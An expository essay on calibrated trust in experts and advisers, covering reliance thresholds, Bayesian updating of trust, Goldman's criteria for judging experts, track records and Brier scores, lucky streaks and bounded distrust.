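# Calibrated trust in experts and advisers: how far to rely on them and when to revise it

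## What calibrated trust is, and what trusting always or never costs

Calibrated trust is trust that matches an adviser's reliability on the question at hand. The adviser may be a person, an institution, an instrument, an AI system or anything else whose answers people use to decide what to believe or do. Too much trust leads people to act on bad advice, and too little leads them to reject good advice. Someone who decides in advance to trust always or never will repeatedly make one of these mistakes.

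Nobody can do without advisers. In *The Trouble with Expertise* (The Philosophers' Magazine), the clinical ethicist Jamie Watson describes a toxicologist friend who tests water after chemical leaks. If the friend said the tap water needed filtering, Watson would filter it, having neither the training nor the time to test it. But experts also go wrong in ways that an outsider can hardly see. Watson notes that they can have conflicts of interest or speak outside their field, and that sometimes a whole field is mistaken.

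Even good advisers err much more often on some questions than on others. Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, estimated how often doctors miss dangerous diseases or diagnose them late. The average was 11.1%, but the rate was 1.5% for heart attacks and 62.1% for spinal abscesses. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, a study of patients on Medicare (US public insurance, mainly for older people), found a rate of 3.2% across ten emergency conditions, using a narrower measure: potential errors in the nine days before an emergency admission. The estimated rate therefore depends a good deal on what researchers count, but it was unusually high for spinal abscess in both studies.

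### Trust, reliance and reliability

An adviser's reliability is the share of questions of a given kind that the adviser gets right. Trust is a person's expectation of that reliability. Reliance is acting on the advice.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use machines, distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about the agent shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if nothing prevents it. An operator may trust an automatic controller, for example, but have no time to switch it on. People may also rely on someone they don't trust. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, by the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), points out that when people have no choice about whom to rely on, their reliance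 is poor evidence of trust. Experiments mostly measure reliance, so they give only indirect evidence of trust. Philosophers disagree about what else trust involves, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* lists optimism, obligation and belief among the candidates. The expectation of help is the part that matters for deciding how far to rely on an adviser.

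Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or not, which gives four outcomes.

| | You follow the advice | You do not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Reliance that pays | Underreliance, if you do worse for it |
| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance, if your own judgement or a check would have done better | Refusal that pays |

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the standard example of overreliance, a doctor who accepts a wrong AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. To count such cases, experimenters commonly have people answer first, then show them the advice and see who switches. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies dropping a right answer for wrong advice as overreliance, and keeping a wrong answer despite right advice as "incorrect self-reliance".

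The same people make both errors. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) followed teams who answered questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. The percentages have different bases, so they don't show which error led to more wrong answers.

### A hundred questions

Suppose you can ask an adviser 100 questions. Seventy are in the adviser's field, where the adviser gets 90% right. The other thirty are outside it, where the adviser gets only 40% right. On your own, you would get 60% of either kind right.

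| Policy | Right in the field (of 70) | Right outside it (of 30) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow | 63 | 12 | 75 |
| Never follow | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Follow only in the field | 63 | 18 | 81 |

Always trusting the adviser gives six fewer right answers than the selective policy, and never trusting gives 21 fewer. Which blanket rule does worse depends on the mix of questions. With 30 questions in the adviser's field and 70 outside it, always following would give 55 right answers, never following 60, and the selective policy 69. The selective policy does best in both mixes because your own 60% accuracy lies between the adviser's accuracy in the field and outside it. If the adviser were right 65% of the time outside the field, always following would be the best policy.

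The example also helps explain three properties that Lee and See use to describe how well a person's trust fits the adviser. *Calibration* is the match between the person's trust and what the adviser can do. Overtrust exceeds the adviser's capability, and distrust falls short of it. *Resolution* is how sharply the person's trust varies with capability. It is poor when large differences in capability lead to only small differences in trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of what the adviser does (functional specificity) or to a particular moment or situation (temporal specificity).

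Someone who expects the adviser to be right 75% of the time on everything is perfectly calibrated in one sense, because that is the adviser's average. But this trust has no resolution, because it ignores the field altogether. Since 75% is better than 60%, this person will always follow the adviser and get 75 right. If their trust becomes slightly more discerning, at 78% in the field and 68% outside it, the average is still 75%, and a 50-point gap in reliability now appears as a 10-point gap in trust. They still always follow, so they get the same 75 right. A third person expects 70% in the field and 50% outside, which is wrong on both counts, but gets 81 right. For decisions, trust needs to fall on the correct side of the point where following the adviser becomes the better choice. Exact calibration matters more when that point moves, as it does when the stakes change.

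Specificity is familiar in everyday life. O'Neill might trust a family doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack, or a schoolteacher to teach a child arithmetic but not citizenship. Temporal specificity is harder because we have to notice that circumstances have changed. A navigation app that was reliable last month may be wrong today about a road that has just closed.

Overreliance and underreliance are usually defined by the outcome of each case. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, and the hundred questions show why. If your errors are independent of the adviser's, then under the selective policy you follow seven wrong answers in the field, about four of them on questions you would have got right alone. Outside the field you ignore 12 right answers and get about five of those questions wrong. Counting by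 outcome therefore gives about nine errors of reliance, even though you are using the best policy available to someone who knows only which field a question belongs to.

Worse, the tally by outcome can suggest that you rely too much when you rely too little. If you followed 70 answers picked at random, you would get 70.5 right on average, fewer than the 75 from always following, which suggests that you follow too little. Yet the tally shows more overreliance (10.5 cases) than underreliance (9). Guo and colleagues describe the same contradiction in published experiments. People with AI help did worse than the AI alone, as if they had relied on it too little, but most of the measured loss came from accepting its wrong recommendations.

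To fix this, they compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They define the level of reliance as the probability that someone takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They use the better of the two blanket rules as a baseline (75 in the example) and the best case-by-case policy as a benchmark (81, if the field is the only clue). They then split a person's shortfall from the benchmark into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. Discrimination loss accounts for nearly all of the random follower's shortfall. I think this is the better way to judge a policy, though the outcome-based terms are still useful for naming single harmful events.

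### When to act on advice

Let *p* be the probability that the advice is right, *B* the gain from following it if it is right, and *C* the loss from following it if it is wrong. Both are measured against what you would do without the advice. Following then has an expected gain of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, which is positive when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

In the hundred questions, applying the rule means comparing the adviser's accuracy with your own, if each right answer scores one point and errors are again independent. When the adviser is right, following gains you a point only if you would have been wrong, so *B* averages 0.4. When the adviser is wrong, following loses you a point if you would have been right, so *C* averages 0.6. The threshold is 0.6 / (0.4 + 0.6), or 60%.

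When the stakes are uneven, the threshold for acting on advice can be almost anywhere. Suppose a friend who is right about mushrooms 90% of the time tells you that the one in your hand is a chanterelle. If you only want to label a photograph, a wrong label does about as much harm as a right one does good, so the threshold is 50% and your friend's word is enough. If you want to eat the mushroom, and poisoning would be 99 times as bad as a good meal would be good, the threshold is 99% and your friend's word is not enough. You trust your friend 90% in both cases, so turning down advice doesn't prove that you distrust the adviser.

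The rule comes from medicine. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, Pauker and Kassirer first described it in 1975, as the probability of disease at which a doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating one who does not. This is the same formula, with *H* in place of *C*. Doctors seem to follow something like it by intuition. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

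*B* and *C* also depend on the person. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease, and the threshold rises with that weight. Two patients can therefore believe the same doctor to the same degree and reasonably choose differently. The simple rule assumes no further check is available. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives one threshold for testing and another for treating without a test, for cases where a doctor can also order a test.

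### Revising trust with Bayes' rule

The threshold rule needs a value for *p*, and *p* should change as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule says by how much, and its simplest form uses odds. A probability of 70% is odds of 7 to 3. To revise the odds of a hypothesis, multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the new observation is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

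new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose you can't tell whether a topic is in the adviser's field. You know only that 70 in 100 questions are, so the odds are 7 to 3 that this topic is. To test the adviser, you ask a question on the topic whose answer you already know.

If the adviser gets it right, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25, and the odds that the answer comes from inside the field rise to 63 to 12, a probability of 84%. If the adviser gets it wrong, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.6, or one sixth, and the odds fall to 7 to 18, a probability of 28%. The counts in the example give the same probabilities, since 63 of the adviser's 75 right answers and 7 of the 25 wrong ones come from inside the field.

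For the next question on the topic, you need the chance that the adviser is right, averaged over the possibilities that the topic is inside or outside their field. That chance was 75% before the trial. After a right answer it rises to 82%, so you would still follow the adviser. After a wrong one it falls to 54%, which is below your own 60%, so your own judgement becomes the better guide. A single wrong answer lowers the chance this much because you were unsure whether the topic lay in the adviser's field. If you had known that it did, you would have expected one wrong answer in ten, and this one would not have changed your estimate.

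Bayes' rule also helps avoid misreading an adviser's record. Doctors miss 62.1% of spinal abscesses, but that doesn't mean 62.1% of their all-clears are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that one patient in 100 with a certain kind of back pain has an abscess and that the doctor never raises a false alarm. The odds of an abscess are 1 to 99 before the visit. An all-clear multiplies those odds by 0.62, which lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.6%. The all-clear is right more than 99% of the time, but it barely changes the patient's estimated risk. With the same starting odds and the 1.5% miss rate for heart attacks, an all-clear would cut the risk to about one in 6,600.

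### The case for a blanket rule

Some people prefer a blanket rule because it takes no effort and avoids mistakes in sorting questions. The selective policy scores 81 only if you can tell which questions lie in the adviser's field. If you misplace a fraction *e* of each kind, your score falls to 81 − 27*e*, and once you misplace more than about 22% of them, you would do better to always follow the adviser. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a broader argument for simple rules in an interview with The Psychologist. He separates risk, where the best option can be calculated, from uncertainty, where people don't know all the alternatives, consequences and probabilities, and he gives "whom to trust" as an example of uncertainty. He says simple rules can predict better than complex statistical models under uncertainty. This seems right to me as a warning against fine distinctions, but it is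 a weaker objection to coarse ones, since "follow the adviser inside the field" is itself a simple rule.

A second reason is protection from manipulation. A confident manner or a false credential can persuade someone who decides case by case, but not someone who never follows advice. This supports only never trusting, since the person who always trusts is the easiest target. The protection also means giving up a lot of good advice. In the example, a dishonest adviser would have to falsify a third of the answers in the field that would otherwise have been right before the selective policy fell to the 60 you get alone. A clever swindler would falsify the answers where the stakes are highest, so the count understates the danger. In medicine, too, blanket distrust would be an overreaction to the figures on missed diagnoses. Newman-Toker and colleagues put the chance of serious harm from misdiagnosis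 at under 0.1% for a patient visiting a doctor for any reason, and conclude that patients should not lose faith in the healthcare system.

O'Neill's answer to both blanket rules is to aim for good judgement about whom to trust, rather than for an amount of trust. In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* she says, "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim." She calls the aim of having more trust stupid, citing the people who handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. If sensible people were asked whether they trust fishmongers or primary school teachers, she says, they would reply "To do what?" and then want to know whether the particular person is competent, honest and reliable in that respect. Her favourite evidence of trustworthiness is that an adviser or seller accepts some risk, as when a shop takes back her socks and refunds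 her without asking questions.

She does not think this is easy, or that it removes the risk. On her account, people need trust only because guarantees are incomplete, so some of it will always be misplaced. In the 2002 lectures she says that well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry, and that agreement among many sources is not enough, since sources borrow from one another. She also concedes that people who cannot check a source or its credentials often withhold trust, and that this is reasonable.

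The evidence on whether people can manage such inquiry is partly encouraging. Lee and See report studies in which people with a strong general tendency to trust were no more gullible than others, and were better at predicting who would prove trustworthy. In *Can facts trump unconditional trust?*, Wegwarth, Wagner and Gigerenzer (2017) surveyed 897 German citizens about cancer screening, on which many doctors make recommendations that the evidence does not support. Giving people the evidence halved the influence of such recommendations.

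## Estimating how reliable an adviser is

To decide when to follow an adviser, you need to estimate how often the adviser is right, but the people who most need advice are usually badly placed to do this. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) considers a harder version of the question, in which a layperson has to choose between two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other, as jurors do when each side brings its own expert witness. Scientists can check each other's claims against their own knowledge of the subject, but Goldman's layperson has no opinions in the field, or none worth relying on.

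Goldman was answering the philosopher John Hardwig, who had called a layperson's reliance on experts blind. Goldman grants that novices usually lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion, but argues that they may still have reasons to think one expert's grounds are better than another's. He lists five places to look for such reasons: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and past record.

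### What a layperson can check

Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth only people in the field can judge. A layperson can still see how experts respond to each other. If one expert replies to every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first knows more. He gives less weight to speed and fluency, since a coached witness can have both. The philosopher Thomas Grundmann, in his chapter *Experts*, doubts that performance in debate deserves substantial weight, because a quack can raise objections and answer them quickly, and a novice lacks the knowledge to judge whether the answers are good.

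Agreement among experts is harder to check than it looks. Anyone can count how many experts agree, but sources borrow from one another, as O'Neill warned, and borrowed agreement adds nothing. Goldman's examples are a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour you hear from several people who all accepted it uncritically.

He makes the point precise with likelihood ratios. Suppose an expert would endorse a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The endorsement multiplies the odds by four, which raises the probability of the claim from 50% to 80%. If an equally reliable expert who investigated independently also endorses it, the odds multiply by four again and the probability rises to 94%. Someone who always follows the first expert would agree whether the claim was true or false, so their ratio is 1 and the probability stays at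 80%. The ratio is also 1 for someone who follows the first expert only 40% of the time, as long as that 40% doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.

The second expert's agreement can be useful evidence even if they aren't completely independent. Someone who listens to the first expert's reasoning and checks it for flaws would sometimes catch a mistake. If this person agrees 90% of the time when the first expert is right and 60% of the time when the first expert is wrong, their agreement raises the probability that the first expert is right from 80% to 86%. Because agreement between experts who influence each other adds less evidence, the side with more experts can be less likely to be right. If each expert is 80% reliable, three independent experts outweigh ten on the other side who all follow one leader, by odds of 16 to 1.

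Credentials are quick to look up. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because the people who award a degree certify that the holder has mastered what they regard as the field's methods and facts. *Expertise Explained* (2025) points out that patients rely on cues such as the white coat and the stethoscope because they rarely have the time or the will to test a surgeon's skill. But past credentials don't guarantee that a person's judgement on a particular question is reliable today. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS. A whole profession may also certify skills that its members don't have. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that this was true of much of the mental health profession.

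An expert's interests are often among the easier things to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company funding. The gap doesn't prove distortion, since companies may choose to fund studies of the drugs that look best. But because so few company-funded reports were unfavourable, a reader can learn much more from an unfavourable one than from another that isn't. The hardest bias for a novice to notice is one that a whole field shares. If researchers in a field all overstate their evidence to outsiders to win funding, a novice won't detect it by consulting more of them or by asking what they think of one another.

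### Why Goldman favours the record

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that laypeople can't check at one time can become checkable later. This answers the objection that someone who can't judge a field's current claims can't judge its past ones either. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. The same is true of repairs and treatments. You may not know what is wrong with an air conditioner, but you can tell whether it runs after the technician has left.

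Records like these are stronger evidence when a guess would probably fail. If people who know the answer always get it right and everyone else guesses at random, a correct yes-or-no answer only doubles the odds that an adviser knows. Naming the one repair that works out of 10,000 possibilities multiplies those odds by 10,000. Experts with good records also train others and can vouch for them, so a novice who has checked a few teachers' records has some reason to trust their many students.

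Goldman concedes that novices can only occasionally find out experts' track records. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to collect them. Grundmann adds that scientists check many predictions in laboratories, where outsiders can't interpret the results, and that subjects such as history, mathematics and philosophy make few predictions. He includes biology among these subjects, which seems too strict, since he also counts forecasts of a pandemic's course among the things laypeople can check. He advises laypeople to look first for membership of the scientific community, which under good conditions selects for competence, and then to accept the view most of its members share. Anyone who learns that the selection has gone wrong, as it did with race theory in Nazi Germany, should withdraw that trust.

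### The objection that judging experts takes expertise

Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that novices can't use Goldman's criteria well without the expertise they lack. A well-prepared lobbyist can out-debate a climate scientist. Agreement among experts is evidence only if they are suitably independent, but scientists constantly rely on one another for data and theories, and it takes knowledge of a field to tell healthy dependence from groupthink. Dissenters can also have excellent credentials, and each side accuses the other of being swayed by money. Track records may be disputed too. Experts still disagree about whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered mortality, even though deaths are among the easiest outcomes to count.

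Levy concludes that people can use the criteria only to extend trust they already have. People who trust universities will trust those with university degrees, while people who trust unreliable institutions apply the same tests just as conscientiously and end up trusting unreliable people. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, give this some indirect support. They say there is no systematic account yet of how novices choose experts, but evidence reviewed by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier suggests that people already consider a source's past performance, its incentives and how many others agree. If so, reminding people of Goldman's list won't correct much misplaced trust.

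The eclipse is a good test of the objection because a novice in Santa Fe can check the prediction without trusting universities or journals. This kind of record can therefore create trust where there was none. Levy accepts something close to this for simple cases. Anyone can see whether a mechanic's repair worked, or whether ChatGPT is producing nonsense. But he shows that such checks soon reach their limits. New brake pads that work well are evidence that the mechanic can fit them, but they don't show that the old ones needed replacing. To find that out, you would have to compare many mechanics and allow for how and where their customers drive. Levy adds that disputes a plain record can settle tend not to last, so those that continue are mostly ones where a record doesn't help. That seems right about public controversies, but most advice isn't the subject of one, and people choosing a plumber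 or a navigation app can learn a good deal from results.

Levy is less convincing when he concludes that a criterion can't help a novice if both sides can appeal to it. Suppose scientists would reach near-unanimity in nine out of ten cases where a claim was true, and groupthink would produce it in two out of ten cases where the claim was false. Consensus would then multiply the odds that the claim is true by 4.5, even though the dissenters have an explanation for it. Levy could reply that a novice has no good way to arrive at the two-in-ten figure, and that someone who already distrusts scientists will put it at nine in ten and learn nothing from the consensus. This part of his objection stands, because how far a consensus should move people depends on what they already have reason to believe about those who agree.

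Grundmann describes a real dispute that shows both the strength and the limits of Levy's case. In January 2019, the lung specialist Dieter Köhler and the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann debated the harm from nitrogen oxides on a German talk show, while cities were considering bans on diesel cars. Köhler and 113 co-signatories, mostly doctors, had argued that slightly exceeding the legal limit could not be toxic, because smokers inhale vastly more. On the show, Köhler was quick and had common sense on his side, while Wichmann argued awkwardly and cited study after study. Both were professors, and the press reported that the audience was baffled. According to Grundmann, viewers could have learned from Wikipedia that Wichmann did research on the toxic effects of nitrogen oxides and that Köhler, a hospital director, never had. They could also have learned that the overwhelming majority of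 experts shared Wichmann's view.

That search takes minutes and requires no knowledge of toxicology, which counts against Levy. But it depends on some trust in Wikipedia and in the scientists whose work it describes, which is what he means by extending trust. Grundmann doesn't say whether any viewers tried the search. Levy proposes changing the surroundings in which people choose. When trade became too anonymous for personal reputation to work, societies developed trade associations, stock exchanges and regulation, and he thinks the supply of information now needs something similar.

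### How much a short record shows

Suppose an adviser has answered ten questions of the same kind and got nine right. The obvious estimate of the adviser's reliability is 90%, but ten answers are not many. Bayes' rule allows for this. Begin with a flat prior, which treats every reliability from 0 to 100% as equally probable. Then weight each possible reliability *r* by how probable it makes the record. For nine right answers and one wrong one, the weight is proportional to *r*⁹(1 − *r*). By this measure the record favours a reliability of 90% over one of 60% by nearly ten to one. The average over all the possibilities comes out as a simple formula:

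estimate = (right answers + 1) / (all answers + 2).

| Record | Estimated reliability | Range with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 right out of 3 | 80% | about 40% to 99% |
| 9 right out of 10 | 83% | about 59% to 98% |
| 10 right out of 10 | 92% | about 72% to nearly 100% |
| 90 right out of 100 | 89% | about 83% to 94% |

The estimate from a hundred answers, 89%, is close to the 83% from ten, but has less than a third of the spread. One more wrong answer would lower it only to 88%, while the estimate from ten would fall to 77%.

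How long a record you need depends on the decision. If you would get 60% right on your own, a record of nine right answers out of ten is enough, because it makes the probability 97% that the adviser is more reliable than you are. Before eating a wild mushroom on a friend's word, you might want the estimated chance that the friend is right to be at least 99%. If you judged the friend only by record, they would have to identify 98 mushrooms in a row correctly to reach that threshold.

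The flat prior makes sense only if you know nothing about advisers of this kind. Suppose you know that they typically get about 60% of answers right, and you give that knowledge the weight of ten answers. If an adviser gets nine out of ten right, your estimate of their reliability is then 75%, instead of the 83% from a flat prior. If they get 90 out of 100 right, the estimate is 87% instead of 89%, so the prior matters less as the record grows.

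### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Many advisers give probabilities, which are hard to judge from a single case. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of a dry day and it rains, the forecast may still have been good. A long record shows whether the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the days given a 70% chance of staying dry, seven in ten should stay dry.

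As with trust, calibration alone isn't enough. Where 70% of days are dry, a forecaster can be calibrated by giving a 70% chance of dry weather every day. Useful forecasts also discriminate, giving dry weather a higher probability on days that turn out dry than on days that turn out wet.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures both qualities at once. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and take

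Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)².

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. Suppose half the days have a 95% chance of staying dry and the other half a 45% chance. Three forecasters might do as follows.

| Forecaster | Forecast on the 95% days | Forecast on the 45% days | Brier score |
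|---|---|---|---|
| Says the same every day | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Tells the days apart | 95% | 45% | about 0.15 |
| Tells them apart but exaggerates | 100% | 10% | 0.21 |

The first score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. The second forecaster's average score is 0.0475 on the better days and 0.2475 on the doubtful ones. In general, the score equals the unpredictability of the outcomes (0.21 here), minus a credit for discrimination, plus a penalty for poor calibration. The exaggerator gets a credit of 0.0625 for sorting the days correctly and an equal penalty for overstatement, so the final score is 0.21.

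For the person taking the advice, poor discrimination is a more serious fault than poor calibration. Someone who notices that this forecaster's "10%" days stay dry 45% of the time can correct the forecasts without losing any information. A forecast of 70% every day can't be corrected this way, because it doesn't distinguish one day from another. Discrimination also helps the user decide which answers to follow. In the hundred questions, if an adviser claimed to be 90% sure inside the field and 40% sure outside it, you could follow only the confident answers and get the same 81 right as someone who could recognise the field.

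### Easy cases, missing failures and lucky streaks

An adviser can have a good record because they took mostly easy questions. Suppose one adviser gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, and a second gets 95% and 60%. The second is better at both, but if the first takes 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, and the second takes 20 easy and 80 hard, the first scores 86% overall and the second 67%. The comparison is fairer if both answer the same questions, or if their scores on easy and hard questions are compared separately.

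Brier scores also depend on how predictable the local weather is. In a place where 95% of days are dry, a forecaster who gives a 95% chance of a dry day every day scores 0.0475 without any skill. That looks far better than the 0.15 of the forecaster who could tell the days apart. Comparing each forecaster with someone who knows only the local average helps correct for this. The forecaster who scored 0.15 improves on that baseline by about 30%, while the one in the dry place doesn't improve on it.

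Missing failures are even more misleading. An adviser who is right half the time but reports every success and only one failure in ten will seem right 91% of the time. Some records are false. According to a complaint by the SEC, the US markets regulator, a self-proclaimed psychic attracted investors with a newsletter that claimed, "I have called ALL the highs and lows of the market". Selective reporting also occurs, in a milder form, in honest research. Levy notes that studies which find no effect often go unpublished, so even a careful summary of the published ones may exaggerate the effect. A list of predictions is much safer evidence if the adviser published all of them before the outcomes.

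Even a complete list can mislead its recipient. Suppose a newsletter publisher writes to 1,024 people, telling half that the market will rise next week and half that it will fall. The publisher drops the 512 who got the wrong prediction and repeats this with the rest. After ten weeks, one reader has seen ten correct predictions in a row. The formula for small records would give this reader an estimate of 92%, but the next prediction has only a 50% chance of being right.

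The error comes from the flat prior, which treats great skill at predicting markets as common. A forecaster who was right 90% of the time would produce ten straight successes about 35% of the time, while each person on the publisher's list has a 1 in 1,024 chance of seeing them. The streak therefore multiplies the odds of real skill by about 357. If only one newsletter in 100,000 came from such a forecaster, the chance that this one did would still be below 0.4%. Someone who only hears the lucky reader's story learns even less, because the scheme guarantees that some reader will have one to tell.

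Even without fraud, an adviser can have a perfect record by luck. If 1,024 people guess the market's direction each week for ten weeks, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is right every time. Anyone who then hires the best performer is choosing them for their luck. The safest test is how well the adviser does on predictions made after you chose them.

### When everyone follows the best record

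Luck can mislead a whole community even when every record is complete, accurate and public. Alice Huang demonstrates this in *Track Records* with a simulation in which scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads, choosing among six possibilities from never to always. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates by Bayes' rule, with random errors that are larger for some scientists than for others. Their beliefs imply a prediction for the next toss, which is scored using a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. Everyone can see everyone else's average score so far.

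Huang simulates two communities of scientists. In one, the scientists rank each other by record but form their beliefs from their own tosses alone. In the other, they also move towards the average belief of the top-ranked scientists. These scientists differ in how much weight they give to others and in how many they consult, from the top 5% to the top half. Huang ran the simulation 600 times, for 100 rounds each. The scientists who listened to the best performers ended up less accurate on average than those who worked alone. In their community, the highest-ranked scientists were also much less likely to have the most accurate beliefs.

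The problem starts with early luck. If 30 people guess the tosses of a fair coin, there is a 61% chance that at least one gets the first five right. In Huang's community, everyone soon hears about such successes and shifts towards the lucky scientists' beliefs, including their errors. After that, everyone's opinions are so similar that further records can hardly distinguish between them. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and one scientist says 70% and another says 72%, it would take about 8,400 tosses to tell with reasonable confidence which of them is closer.

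Huang tested this explanation by changing the rules. The scientists' accuracy improved greatly when they waited until the 51st round before consulting anyone. It improved only modestly when half of them chose their sources at random, because they then listened to some poor performers too. Neither remedy is easy to apply. Long records may be slow or expensive to collect, and each scientist has good reason to consult the best performers and leave the random choices to others.

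The result depends on how people learn from records. Huang discusses a similar 2022 model by Bruner and Holman, in which scientists learn more slowly and see only the results of the people they consult, and the unreliable ones gradually learn to consult the reliable ones. Huang also suggests a possible real case, though she calls the parallel imperfect. Many researchers built on early psychology findings about priming (the idea that subtle cues change behaviour) before others failed to replicate them. For a layperson, Huang's model is mainly a reason to be cautious about prestige. If experts became prominent through a few early successes and their colleagues then followed them, their reputation and their colleagues' agreement are largely the same evidence counted twice.

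### Trusting a source on some claims and not others

Many sources have no tidy list of predictions and are more reliable on some claims than on others. *Bounded Distrust*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, grades trust in such sources by type of claim. Alexander is a liberal who doesn't trust FOX News, but he would believe it if it reported a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium with live footage, or showed a police press conference naming the suspect. A slanted story brings complaints from people who complain anyway, while an invented shooting would cause a scandal that might close the network. Alexander thinks biased sources generally know which lines they can't safely cross, and that a careful audience can know them too.

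He applies the same reasoning to the other side of politics. A Washington Post article suggested that Abraham Lincoln was friends with Karl Marx. Most of its statements were literally true, and few people looked at it closely. The Post also reported that nobody had rigged the 2020 US election, which every major institution was examining. A conservative who thinks the Marx article was misleading can therefore still believe the Post's election reports.

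Alexander extends this to experts. Swedish researchers who found that immigrants committed a disproportionate share of some crimes faced misconduct proceedings, which he regards as a sign of political bias. But he had never heard experts say outright that the finding was false. He infers that experts may discourage unwelcome research but will seldom endorse a clear falsehood, so he treats climatologists' joint statements that humans are warming the planet as good evidence. The inference depends on his impression of what experts refuse to say, and he admits that it is a bold claim that could be wrong. He also thinks that many people can't tell what experts will refuse to say, and that distrusting everything may be safer for them than believing everything.

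In *On Bounded Distrust* (2022), Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that such lines exist but argues they are harder to find than Alexander suggests, and that they move. He thinks institutions mostly kept to the old rules in 1995, and that by 2022 the consequences for breaking them had become milder. Alexander had written that everyone knows where the lines are. Mowshowitz replies that he doesn't, and that people who feel sure often disagree with one another.

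He also gives separate reasons for believing the stadium report, each of which a reader can check. The report includes specific physical claims that would soon be exposed if they were false. The network would lose a lot from an error compared with what it could gain, and the story doesn't suit its politics. There is live footage, and the network doesn't habitually tell this kind of lie. If there were no footage and the story came from a network that would like it to be true, his confidence would fall from near certainty to about 95%. He would still probably believe it, but he would check again if his life depended on it.

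A good record on one type of claim may also be a poor guide when the stakes are unusually high. Mowshowitz uses the poker phrase "One Time" for the moment when a source decides that a lie is worth losing its credibility. The more people trust a source on a type of claim, the more it can gain by deceiving them about it. One reader objected that easily checked public events make up less than 1% of the news, which would make the method much less useful. Mowshowitz replied that things were not quite that bad, because if you assume that sources pursue their interests skilfully, you can infer a good deal more from what they choose to say.

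## When a treatment that works nine times in ten fails

Suppose a doctor tells you that a treatment works 90% of the time. You take it, and it fails. The doctor may still have been right, even if it's natural to feel otherwise, because a treatment with that success rate fails for about ten of every 100 patients. If it worked for all 100, the doctor's figure would look too low.

The failure doesn't show that you were wrong to take the advice, either. If the only alternative worked 60% of the time, you chose the better odds, and the next person with your illness should make the same choice. One failure would prove the doctor wrong only if the doctor had promised that the treatment always works. But an adviser should be excused in this way only if they gave the odds in advance, since anyone can say after a failure that nothing works every time.

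How far the argument excuses the doctor depends on how well you know the 90%. If it comes from a trial in which 900 of 1,000 similar patients recovered, the formula for short records gives an estimate of 89.9%, and adding your own case lowers it to 89.8%. You practically know the rate, and the treatment's failure in your case is practically no evidence against the treatment or the advice. But patients often have only the doctor's word for the figure. The doctor may have misremembered the trial, or the patients in it may have been younger and healthier than you.

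### When the 90% is in doubt

Suppose you are 95% sure that the doctor's figure of 90% is right, and you think there is a 5% chance that the real success rate is 50%. A failure has a 10% chance if the doctor is right and a 50% chance if the real rate is 50%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.5, or one fifth. The odds in favour of the doctor's figure fall from 19:1 to 3.8:1, and your confidence in it falls from 95% to 79%. A second, independent failure would divide the odds by five again and lower your confidence to 43%.

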